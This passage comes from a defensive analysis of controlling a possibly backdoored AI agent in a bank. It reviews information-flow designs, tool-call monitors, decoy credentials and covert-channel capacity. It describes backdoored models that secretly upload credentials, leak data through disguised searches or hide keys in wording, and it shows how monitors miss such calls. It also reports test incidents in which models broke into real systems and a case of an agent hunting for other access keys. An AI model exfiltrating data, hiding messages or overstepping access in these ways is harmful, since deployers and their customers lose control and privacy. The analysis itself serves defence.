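The US Department of Defense accepted some leakage. Its criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983, required developers of systems in the higher classes to look for covert channels, and Gligor's guide explained how to estimate each channel's speed and what to do about it. The criteria recommend eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, and slowing any that remain to 1 bit per second or less. The system should be able to record the use of channels above 0.1 bits per second, but slower ones can be ignored.

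Gligor found the justification for these numbers less than satisfactory, because the right limit depends on the secret. He gave the example of a collection of 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, far above the limit, would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it would leak 18 images, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and would probably attract attention. He thought that tolerable. His second example was a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, the whole key would leak in under 11 minutes, so he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. A bank has both kinds of secret, bulky customer records and short passwords, and would need a separate calculation of how much of either could leak through a model's ordinary outputs.

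Recording the use of a channel is of limited help. Gligor notes that covert use often looks like innocent activity, and that auditors generally cannot recover what leaked because the sender can encrypt it first.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, concedes that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated". An agent can still convey information through the timing or length of its outputs, whether it makes a request at all, or its choice among several acceptable summaries. The proposed remedies are to release requests in batches at fixed times, pad outputs to a standard size, require fixed templates for sensitive work and limit the overall rate.

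### What an enforced boundary buys

The basic guarantee in premises 1 and 2 still holds. If the tooling has no payment tool, and no other tool that can have the same effect, the model cannot make a payment, whatever someone trained into it. A reference monitor enforces this, using ordinary software to check every request before it is carried out.

*Trident* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that every action its agent carries out complies with a root policy, even if the agent's language models misbehave. In the paper's running example, an employee asks an assistant to deal with a caterer's email, which contains an invoice and several requests, and to pay from the team's account. The company's administrator writes the root policy in advance, and neither the agent nor the employee can change it. It allows email within the company and to vendors on file, and payments of at most $5,000 to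 those vendors. One language model plans the actions without reading the email, a second reads the email but has no permissions, and a third writes the rules for the task. A reference monitor checks every output of all three.

The root policy has to cover every task in the office, so it is too loose for any one of them. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its current task needs. For the caterer's email, the task's limits allow one payment and replies to two people. The monitor also keeps a record of earlier actions, because several payments can each stay under a cap and together exceed it. The bank could adopt the same arrangement and calculate the most a hostile model could pay out, without knowing anything about its weights.

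The monitor cannot verify that the payment is right. The amount appears only in the caterer's email, so the policy can cap it but has no trusted record to check it against. A hostile model could pay the right caterer $4,900 for a $490 lunch without breaking any rule. Lampson set aside this problem of a service that does not perform as advertised, but his reason is weaker here because the wrong output is evidence only if someone recognises it as wrong.

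Lampson's masking rule does not help with output that a deployer has to allow. The customer can calculate a bill independently, but not the body of an email or a piece of code. Fixed forms and short lists of permitted answers narrow the output, but a useful assistant always has some choice in what it writes.

### Information-flow control for AI agents

Recent designs apply the older theory to prompt injection. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is one of the best known. In CaMeL, as described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model with no tools reads emails and web pages and extracts what the plan needs, such as a client's name. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks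 those records against a set of rules. Text in an email can alter a value but cannot add a step to the plan. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for AI agents, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which uses two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and the integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Anything the model produces inherits the strictest combination of the labels on everything the model has read. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both.

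Tools may send data only to people named on its label, and may take a consequential action, such as sending money, only if untrusted material had no part in the decision. FIDES hides untrusted material from the planning model and lets a separate model answer narrow questions about it, so that one stray web page does not block everything afterwards. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo.

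### When the planning model is hostile

Most of these designs assume the model itself is sound. Costa and colleagues explicitly trust the model, and *Trident* assumes the attacker cannot modify the weights. *SPA* (2026), a related design for agents that keep information between tasks, excludes alignment failures that arise independently of information flow. *CONTINUITY* (2026) comes closer to addressing a compromised model. Its adversary can make the planning model request any operation, but the system treats each request only as data until a verifier admits it.

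A proof may hold under weaker assumptions than its authors state, though, so it is worth taking the guarantees one at a time.

| Guarantee | If the planning model is hostile |
|---|---|
| Actions outside the administrator's fixed policy never happen | Holds |
| Data goes only to people its label names | Holds for the content of tool calls, but not for what their choice, order or timing reveals |
| Consequential actions rest only on trusted material | Holds on paper, but no longer protects the deployer |
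| Hostile text can steer the agent only within a fixed budget | Holds, but the model decides what the available courses of action are |
| Limits that a model writes for the task | Fail if the same weights write them |

The confidentiality rule still holds when the model is compromised because an output's label depends on what the model read, not on what it did with it. Costa and colleagues' proof treats the model as a deterministic function from text to text, and does not seem to require the model to be honest. The proof establishes a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two databases d₁ and d₂ differ only in their secrets, so they look the same to an outsider. If the agent carries out the same operations g on both, the results g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also look the same to the outsider.

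This rule is weaker than noninterference, since it compares only runs with the same operations. An agent can satisfy it and still reveal a secret yes-or-no answer to anyone watching by taking one action for yes and another for no. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would forbid almost any outward action after the agent has read something confidential. A sound model reveals little this way, and only by accident, but a hostile one could do it deliberately. Their proof does not cover leaks through timing or message length.

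*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) presents a programming language for agents with a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference. The proof does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. *PACE* (2026), which screens tool calls for agents already in use, uses noninterference only as a standard of comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

The integrity rule is much less effective against compromised weights. It checks whether everything the model read was trustworthy, which makes sense if the danger comes from text. But compromised weights can be triggered by a date, and an employee may type an honest request on that day. Because everything the model read was trusted, the harmful action that follows is labeled trusted too.

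One could repair this by treating the weights as another input to each output, with their own label. Downloaded weights are public but untrusted. Because they are public, including them changes no confidentiality label, so the confidentiality rule still holds. But they make every output untrusted, so the integrity rule blocks every consequential action. The agent can still propose actions, but a person has to approve each one.

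*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of labelling to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program. The software tracks which files and websites each command actually uses, and holds back changes to files until it has checked them. In one test, no attack succeeded even though the attackers fully controlled the model's outputs once it had read the injected text. But the restrictions depend on the untrusted label that the injected text had already given the session, so a model that turned hostile without reading anything suspicious would not trigger them.

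Kim and colleagues also describe a looser policy, which lets data go to people its label does not name as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision. A deployer who suspects the weights shouldn't use that exception. For plans in the style of CaMeL, Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs, which can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer without approval" no matter who wrote the plan. But their labels treat any constant in the plan as trusted, including an email address that the planning model supplied. A list of permitted addresses that the administrator maintains is therefore safer than a rule that accepts any address labeled trusted.

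Limiting a model to narrow answers does not stop it from giving dishonest ones. *APPA* (2026) describes another labelling system, in which a confined copy of the agent reads untrusted material and can return only an answer in a fixed format. The paper acknowledges that a malicious copy "can still select an allowed false value". For example, a yes-or-no answer about whether an invoice is genuine carries a single bit, which can leak very little of a secret but is enough to get a false invoice paid.

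*Trident* proves that an attacker who writes a hostile email can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, where b is the number of bits that the monitor lets through to the planning model. With a budget of three bits, there are eight courses. This bound still holds if the planning model is compromised, but it loses most of its value because all eight courses could be harmful, within the limits of the policy. If the model that writes the task's limits runs on the same weights, it could also make them as loose as the root policy allows. The deployer is then left with only the root policy, whose limits are real but broad.

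### Control the deployer only believes it has

All these guarantees concern the tooling as its designers describe it. *Trident*'s proof, for example, assumes that the monitor works, that the tools meet their specifications and that the administrator has correctly identified the trusted sources. The proof does not cover any connection in the real system that the description omits.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an account of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking abilities. An outside partner had built the test exercises. Each one told the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information, and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository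 that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained in July that neither company had known about the open connection. The earliest incident was in January, but Anthropic discovered the problem only in late July, when a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to review its own records. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

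Anthropic did not know exactly which tests had been open to the internet. Its first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. A fourth incident turned up in those tests in August. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

These models had been told to attack something, and nobody had planted anything in them. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but later concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

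Anthropic is an expert deployer and knew its tests were dangerous. Yet for about six months it wrongly believed that the models were offline, and it told them so in their instructions. A bank with an ordinary IT department should probably expect to make similar mistakes. Such mistakes are at least easier to find than a backdoor, because a deployer can test its own network directly. In its July account, Anthropic names two precautions that would have helped, which are checking every path to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs while they ran.

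## Misusing the tools the model has been given

Premise 3 is that automatic checks can recognise harm done through the routes a deployer has to leave open. The simplest test is a tool call that the tooling allows but nobody asked for, such as a payment the customer never requested or a command that copies passwords off the machine. The harmful request is in the log as readable text, so automatic checks should be able to catch it if they can catch any harm at all.

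### Why a list of permissions cannot settle the matter

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an agent with a tool for sending money. If a user asks it to refund the person who paid them last week, the agent should use the tool. If the user asks for a summary of their inbox, the same call is theft. A fixed list of permissions has to allow the tool or forbid it, so it either leaves theft possible during the inbox summary or blocks the refund.

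Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that whether an action is secure depends on its context, which includes who gave the instruction, what they wanted, what has happened so far and who may see which data. Two identical calls to delete the same file can be routine cleanup in one context and an attack in another. Their framework traces each action back to the input whose instruction the agent followed. That helps when a hostile email caused the action, but a backdoor needs no such instruction, and their threat model excludes tampering during training. If the weights are suspect, a check has to compare the call with what the user asked for.

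One way to do this is to write a new set of rules for every request. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposed that a language model draft the rules from the request and other trusted context, and that ordinary software enforce them. Sapien, which Google researchers built, also considers what the agent has already done. If the user types "Pay my Acme invoice", its rules can require the agent to read the list of invoices first, then pay only Acme, and only an amount on that list. If the list is trustworthy, these rules would block a $4,900 payment for a $490 lunch, whereas a fixed cap of $5,000 would allow it.

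Tiffany and colleagues explicitly allow for an attacker who has modified the agent's weights. They counted an attack as possible if the rules permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attack's goal. On AgentDojo, simple lists of the tools each task needed ruled out 83 to 87 per cent of 949 attacks, and Sapien's rules ruled out 93 to 95 per cent. The other benchmark, Toolathlon, has longer tasks, and its attacks misuse the same tools the task requires. On Toolathlon, the lists ruled out 32 per cent of 212 attacks and Sapien 65 per cent. Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed, but it lengthened the average Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

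These figures assume that a sound model wrote the rules, although in the experiments the same model also did the work. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces loose rules. More than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, usually text the agent wrote. One attacker's goal on Toolathlon was to change a job candidate's rejection into a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback, and no rule about which file the agent may write to would prevent that.

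Some tool calls are also harder to check than others. A payment tool takes a recipient and an amount, and a rule can check both. Programming agents usually have a tool that runs any command, and working out what a command will do is much harder.

### A hidden call beside the real one

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) describes a backdoor built for agents of this kind. The attacker trains and publishes an open-weight model but does not control the machine it later runs on, what users ask, or how anyone monitors it. The victim chooses the model for its benchmark scores, runs it privately and may watch its tool calls, but does not inspect the weights. Apart from the very broad command tool, these are the conditions under which people make the strong claim.

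The researchers backdoored two Qwen models, with four billion and eight billion parameters. When the date in the standing instructions is before 2026, each model does its software tasks normally. Once the year is 2026, it still makes the tool call the task needs, but adds another that uploads the user's credentials to storage the attacker controls.

Six backdoored versions each received 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it. The hidden call appeared on at least 99.6 per cent of the triggered requests and at most 0.6 per cent of the others. In 95 to 97 per cent of cases it came alongside the call the user wanted, so someone skimming the log would find it among genuine calls.

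None of the models' replies in this test mentioned the upload. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of each text fragment more random, the share that mentioned it stayed below 0.4 per cent. When the researchers inserted the same call and its result into conversations with the original models, more than 90 per cent of their replies mentioned the upload, so the omission came from the attacker's training. In a system like the meeting assistant, the employee sees only the request and the final sentence, and so would not learn of the theft.

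Benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either, since they did not contain the trigger. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the larger backdoored models scored within 0.6 points of the original. The smaller ones lost about six points, but a clean model that went through the same fine-tuning without the hidden behaviour lost about seven, so the backdoor did not cause the drop. Tests of safety and factual accuracy also failed to distinguish the models. On one of them, XSTest, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones.

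### What caught it

Pallakonda and colleagues' main defence is a monitor that checks each tool call before the tooling runs it. A small classifier rates the call as safe, warning or critical, based on the call alone, in about four milliseconds. Critical calls then go to a general-purpose language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request warrants the call. The monitor doesn't need access to the monitored model's weights. The team ran it on 10,007 calls, 3,181 of them malicious.

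| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False-alarm rate | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a judge of 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

They recommend the version with the two-billion-parameter judge, which a deployer can run in-house. It sent 42.9 per cent of all calls to the judge, a share that was high mostly because nearly a third of the test calls were malicious. Only 16.35 per cent of the harmless calls went to the judge, and the overall share in ordinary use should be closer to that.

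The perfect detection rate needs much more caution, because all 3,181 malicious calls were the same command placed in different conversations. The test shows that the monitor recognises one theft very consistently, but not how many other kinds it would recognise. The command did not appear in the classifier's training data, which counts in the classifier's favour. But it was an undisguised theft of credentials, and the classifier's designers had told it to rate such thefts as critical. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give no margin of error for the detection rate.

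The classifier's raw scores show how much depends on that single example. On a scale from 0 to 1, every malicious call scored 0.9969, while the highest-scoring harmless call scored 0.9975. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.99 would cut the classifier's false alarms to 5 per cent and still catch every malicious call, but at 0.999 the classifier would miss them all.

The judge can also overturn the classifier's correct flags, as the smallest judge did for two thefts. In both conversations the user was asking about credentials for cloud storage, so the theft resembled the task, and in one case the judge's output described it as "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step". The resemblance was accidental here, but an attacker who chooses the trigger can choose the subject of the conversation too. The judge's performance also depends on its settings, and in an earlier run at the default temperature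 its detection rate was only 73 per cent and its false-alarm rate 29 per cent.

A similar monitor in daily use provides better evidence on varied attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the company's programming agent. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving a bad call. This is a sensible precaution when the agent's weights are suspect. On 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's staff, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

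The first stage alone missed fewer of those actions (1.8 and 6.6 per cent) but wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. The second stage cleared most of the false alarms but also let through some of the actions that the first stage had correctly flagged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety company Apollo Research later inserted synthetic attacks into real programming sessions. The checker missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after improvements. A bank should probably plan for a miss rate of about this size.

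SilentCall's other two successful defences test the model before deployment. One is to run it at a very high temperature on ordinary requests. The extra randomness weakens the link between the trigger and the hidden behaviour, and at the highest setting the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2 to 4 per cent of requests without the trigger. The clean models never made it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2 per cent, a tester who doesn't know the trigger needs only about 150 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the call at least once. However, the researchers knew which command to look for. A real tester would need something like the classifier to recognise an unfamiliar theft, and the team has not tried that combination on other attacks.

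The other is an audit of the weights. Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, but the backdoored models' weights moved further from the original than those of clean models trained the same way, 2.2 times as far for the smaller model and 1.46 times for the larger. When the team compared models after equal amounts of training, the larger model's ratio fell to 1.25, below the team's suggested threshold of 1.3, although a separate measure of internal activity still distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one. The auditor also needs to know how the publisher trained the model in order to train a clean version for comparison. A site that distributes models might be able to do this, but a bank would struggle. Comparing later versions with the original won't help if the original already contains the backdoor.

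### Theft disguised as a search

An agent can send data out even without a tool that runs commands. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) presents an attack called Back-Reveal on assistants that store personal details about their users and can search the web. The attacker publishes a model tuned for a particular group, such as people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. When a question contains certain ordinary words from that subject, the model reads the stored details with one tool call, sends them to the attacker's server as a search request with another, and still gives the user a helpful answer.

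Zhang and Pei tested three models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, on three subjects. The backdoor worked on more than 94 per cent of triggered questions for every combination of model and subject. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary questions. The models' scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1 per cent.

They also tested two guardrail products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, set up to filter the text that searches return. Ordinary, relevant text from the attacker's server passed both filters more than 98 per cent of the time. Text written to draw further personal details out of the user passed one filter 87 per cent of the time and the other 81 per cent. Neither product inspected the outgoing request, which carried the stolen data, so the results are little evidence of how well a filter on those requests would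 work. A deployer can therefore install a reputable guardrail and still leave outgoing requests unchecked.

The attacker in this case can still reach the model after the download through an open search tool, and the server's replies can steer the conversation towards details still missing from the user's profile. Zhang and Pei calculated that five exchanges could yield about eight of ten personal details, but this is an upper bound from a formula that assumes the user answers every question. If the exchange has only a one-half chance of continuing at each turn, the expected number falls to between two and three.

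### Ten malicious calls in a million

When malicious tool calls are rare, most of a monitor's alarms are false, as with scanners for backdoored models. Suppose a bank's agents make a million tool calls, ten of them malicious. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1.73 per cent of the rest raises about 17,300 false alarms along with the ten real ones.

In general, if a share m of all calls is malicious, and the monitor catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless calls, the share of alarms that are real is

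mc / (mc + (1 − m)f).

If one call in 100,000 is malicious (m = 0.00001), and the monitor catches every malicious call (c = 1) but also flags 1.73 per cent of harmless ones (f = 0.0173), only about one alarm in 1,730 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. A million calls would include ten malicious ones, and Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, measured on different traffic, would still produce about 4,000 false alarms. At Anthropic's miss rate for synthetic thefts, the monitor would also miss about one malicious call in 20.

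Whether 17,300 alarms is too many depends on how quickly they arrive. Reviewing them at one minute each takes 288 hours, or about seven working weeks. This is tedious but possible if the million calls are spread over a year, since that means 47 alarms a day, but nobody will read the alarms if all the calls come in one day.

The calculation is pessimistic for a backdoor like SilentCall, which goes off on nearly every request once its trigger date arrives. Ten in a million is a better model of a backdoor designed to act rarely. SilentCall's alarms would all show the same unfamiliar destination, and a reviewer who sorted them by destination would notice within hours. Sorting also reduces the work in general, because false alarms repeat. The 1,116 harmless calls that SilentCall's classifier flagged came from only 544 different commands.

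A deployer can avoid reading most flagged calls by having the tooling refuse them automatically. Anthropic's agent receives the refusal as a message and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the tooling stops and requests human input. This works well for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it gives a compromised agent more chances to get a harmful call past the monitor. If the monitor misses 7 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 20 per cent. A bank that distrusts its model's weights should therefore alert someone the first time the monitor blocks an attempt to send credentials out, and keep automatic retries for less serious cases.

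### Fixed destinations

Some safeguards avoid the base-rate problem because they don't depend on judging what a call is for. SilentCall and Back-Reveal both need to reach a server the attacker controls. If the network lets the agent connect only to addresses on an approved list, the stolen data cannot go directly to that server, even if the monitor judges the call harmless. Zhang and Pei recommend such lists, along with limits on how much data each tool may send, but did not test them.

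A list of allowed addresses is imprecise when many customers share one service. A company's cloud storage may have the same web address as an attacker's, so the list has to name the account as well as the provider. Similarly, before the agent sends code to an online repository, Anthropic's checker looks up whether that repository is public, private or trusted, since the same command can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. The checker is also meant never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even if the user seems to have agreed.

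Restrictions on an agent's tools and records of how it uses them should both be kept outside the agent's control. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that unusual tool calls or outgoing traffic may reveal a backdoor, but only if somebody logs and inspects them where the agent can't interfere. An agent that can run any command on the machine that stores its logs may be able to edit them.

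Some agents can't work with a fixed list because their job is to search the open web. For these, Zhang and Pei suggest separating the tools so that an agent that has read private memory can't send arbitrary requests without special permission. This makes the agents somewhat less convenient. A carer's assistant, for example, would need someone's approval to use what it knows about the patient in a search for local services.

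### Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

An agent can leak only the credentials it has. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes a test in which a mock website asked only for an email address. An agent running on an uncensored model entered the address, its password and two access keys. Okta sells identity software and has an interest in the problem, but the example shows that an agent can leak credentials even if nobody has planted a backdoor.

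The tooling can hold the credentials instead. The model then specifies "the customer database" by name, and the tooling adds the password when it connects. The agent's commands should also run in an environment without credentials, because SilentCall stole its data from the machine where the commands ran. With this arrangement, the same upload would have contained nothing of value.

Hiding a credential from the model doesn't stop the model from using whatever the credential opens. An agent that can't see the payment system's password can still request a payment, so the limits on each tool matter just as much when credentials are hidden. Hiding credentials also doesn't protect information that the agent needs for its work. For example, an assistant has to read a customer's account to answer questions about it.

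### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake password or access key that no legitimate task requires. The deployer leaves it where a thief would look and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that these alarms are rarely false because a decoy has no proper use. A decoy also works after a theft, because an attacker who tries the key reveals the theft and perhaps where they are working from.

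Decoy credentials suit the SilentCall case well because that backdoor uploads credentials wholesale and would take the fake ones along with the real ones. The deployer would not need to wait for the attacker to try them, since the tooling can search outgoing requests for the exact text of each decoy. This search has almost no false alarms, but it fails if the model encodes the text first. Before deployment, a tester can also fill an isolated machine with only fake credentials, change the date and other likely triggers, and see whether the model sends any of the credentials out.

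Poorly made decoys are easy to spot. *PHANTOM* gives the example of a cloud access key with a default region and a generic username. The key is correctly formatted but resembles nothing else in the organisation. An attacker who trained the weights months earlier cannot know a particular bank's naming conventions, but can train a model to avoid keys that look like standard fakes. Decoys should therefore follow the bank's own conventions.

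An alarm from a decoy doesn't prove that a model is compromised. Anthropic's record of past incidents includes an overzealous agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys, apparently just to finish its task. That search would have set off a decoy, and the agent's owner would have been right to investigate.

*Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that decoys detect misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and that they detect it only where someone has planted them. An agent will avoid the decoys if it looks for credentials elsewhere, or if it steals only the record it is already working on and sends it out in a reply the customer is expecting.

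## How much secret information ordinary outputs can carry

Suppose the bank's monitor worked perfectly and the tooling blocked every tool call that nobody had asked for. The model would still write replies to customers, and there are thousands of correct ways to tell a customer when a branch opens. A compromised model can choose its wording to encode something else it has read, such as an access key or another customer's balance. The log would contain no forbidden request, and every sentence in the reply would be true.

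Steganography means hiding a message inside text or data that looks ordinary. A deployer may be unable to tell whether a reply contains a hidden message, but it can work out how long one could be.

### Counting the acceptable outputs

If the deployer would accept any of N outputs, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ N bits. A choice between two outputs can carry one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and each doubling of N adds another bit. This maximum is the output's capacity, and no encoding can exceed it, however the attacker trained the weights.

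Suppose the bank restricts its assistant to sixteen fixed replies. Each reply carries at most four bits, so a 128-bit encryption key takes 32 replies. Suppose instead that the assistant writes freely, and a typical reply has 100 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "Hello" or "Good morning". That makes 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable replies, so each can carry up to 100 bits, and the key fits into two. But a gigabyte of customer records is eight billion bits, which would take 80 million replies, or about 22 years at 10,000 replies a day.

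The figure of 100 choices is invented, and real text may offer more. Researchers measure capacity in bits per token, where a token is the fragment of text a model produces at each step. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that hide between two and six bits in each token. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) presents a method for hiding a message in text no longer than the message itself. Methods with such high capacity generally need special software to select each token, and in the bank's case the attacker doesn't control the software that selects tokens. Researchers who trained the leak into the model's weights have mostly worked with one bit per token.

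| What the model may write | Bits per reply | Replies needed for a 128-bit key | Time for a gigabyte at 10,000 replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 fixed replies | 4 | 32 | 548 years |
| Free text with 100 two-way choices | 100 | 2 | 22 years |
| 300 tokens with one bit in each | 300 | 1 | 7 years |
| 300 tokens with six bits in each | 1,800 | 1 | 15 months |

A bank can therefore make bulk theft through wording very slow by limiting how much the model writes. The same limits do little to protect small secrets, such as a nine-digit account number (30 bits) or whether the bank is about to buy a rival (one bit).

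A real leak would be slower than these upper limits, partly because N should count only the outputs that would pass as an answer to the request. If a customer has lost a card, perhaps two of the sixteen fixed replies make sense, so the choice carries one bit and the key takes 128 replies. A model that used all sixteen would leak faster, but most customers would get replies that didn't fit their requests, and some would complain.

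A model that keeps no notes between conversations also cannot remember which parts of a long secret it has already sent. If each reply carried one of the key's 32 pieces, chosen at random, and the attacker could tell which piece it was, collecting all 32 would take about 130 replies on average. A better code would need fewer replies. Even 130 is a small number for an assistant that writes 10,000 replies a day, provided the attacker sees enough of them.

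### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the prisoners' problem, in which two prisoners want to plan an escape by letter. The warden reads every letter and delivers only the ones that look innocent, so the prisoners must hide the plan in what they write. With a compromised AI model, the model is the prisoner writing the letters, the deployer is the warden, and whoever compromised the weights is the other prisoner. Training supplied the code that two prisoners would have agreed on in advance.

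The scheme works only if someone outside sees the output and knows how to decode it. The deployer can't find out who knows the code, but it has some control over who sees the output. An assistant that drafts notes for three employees is a poor channel as long as the notes stay in the building. A customer-service assistant is a much better one, because the attacker can open an account and ask it questions. An attacker who is one customer among thousands still sees only a handful of replies, but a trigger can overcome this limit by making the model put the secret into every reply to that customer.

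The warden's chances depend on how far the altered letters differ from ordinary ones. Christian Cachin, another cryptographer, proposed a way to measure this in 1998, based on relative entropy. Let Q(x) be the probability of a text x in ordinary use, and P(x) its probability when the writer is hiding messages. The relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. If it is zero, the two kinds of text are statistically identical, and a warden who has only the text can do no better than guess. The larger it is, the fewer letters the warden needs to read.

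Suppose the bank's assistant normally ends 90 per cent of its replies with "Kind regards" and 10 per cent with "Best wishes". A compromised model uses the ending to send one bit per reply, so each ending appears half the time. The relative entropy is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits per reply. After ten replies, a warden who knew both patterns would typically find the endings about 165 times as probable if the model was leaking as if it was not.

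The model could avoid this by keeping to the usual proportions. The relative entropy would then be zero, but the ending would carry only 0.47 bits on average, because it is "Kind regards" nine times out of ten whatever the message. This average is the entropy of the ordinary text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) restates the general result that a perfectly hidden message can contain no more information, on average, than the entropy of the text that hides it. Perfect secrecy roughly halves this attacker's capacity, which is not much of an obstacle if the secret is small.

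Cachin's measure also assumes that the warden knows what ordinary letters look like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is circular for language models, because collecting a sample of innocent text requires already knowing which texts are innocent. Another model's text is a poor substitute, since normal output differs a good deal between models. The bank has the same difficulty, because everything its assistant has written came from the weights the bank suspects.

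Anwar and colleagues propose watching what the reader does instead. If a message contains something hidden, a reader who knows the code should make better decisions after reading it than an equally capable reader who doesn't. They call this difference the steganographic gap, and measuring it can reveal a message that no test of the text would find. This could work between two AI agents running in the bank's systems. It is less useful against an outsider, whose decisions the bank never sees.

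### Length and timing

A reply's length and timing can carry secret information even if its wording carries none. If the tooling accepts replies of 100 to 227 words, there are 128 possible lengths, so the length can carry seven bits. If an outsider can tell four different delays apart, the timing can carry another two bits.

The weights cannot pause the calculation, but they determine how many tokens the model produces, and more tokens take longer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tooling removes it, so the delay can vary even when the visible reply is one of sixteen fixed texts. With four distinguishable delays, each reply carries six bits instead of four, and sending the key takes 22 replies instead of 32.

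A reply's size and timing can carry secret information to someone other than its recipient. Encryption hides the words of a reply from someone tapping the connection, but it usually leaves the size and timing visible.

Channels that use the length and timing of replies are easier to close than those that use wording. The tooling can pad every reply to a standard size and release it a fixed time after the question, as AgenticOS proposes. The delay has to be longer than the slowest reply takes, or late replies will leak information. Customers would wait longer for simple answers, but the content would be no worse.

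### A model trained to leak

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) built such a leak into a model's weights. In their scenario, an attacker trains an open-weight model to hide part of whatever it reads in the wording of its answers, then publishes it as a good tool for summaries or email. A company downloads the model and runs it privately on confidential material. The attacker then reads the company's published reports, or sends the company harmless emails and reads the replies. The attacker needs no access to the company's machines, and the model makes no improper tool call.

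Researchers trained two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama and Ministral, on about 405,000 examples. Each prompt contained a four-letter key, an ordinary request, and an instruction never to mention the key. The models learned to answer the request while encoding the key, written as 32 bits, in the first 32 tokens of the answer.

Llama's success rate was 87 per cent on prompts it had seen in training, with new keys. The paper's summary wrongly calls these "held-out prompts", meaning prompts the model had not seen in training. When the prompts were also new, the attacker recovered the whole key from 56 per cent of Llama's answers and 60 per cent of Ministral's. The other headline figure, 97 per cent, is for Ministral when the attacker has three answers carrying the same key and takes a majority vote on each bit, compared with 78 per cent from a single answer.

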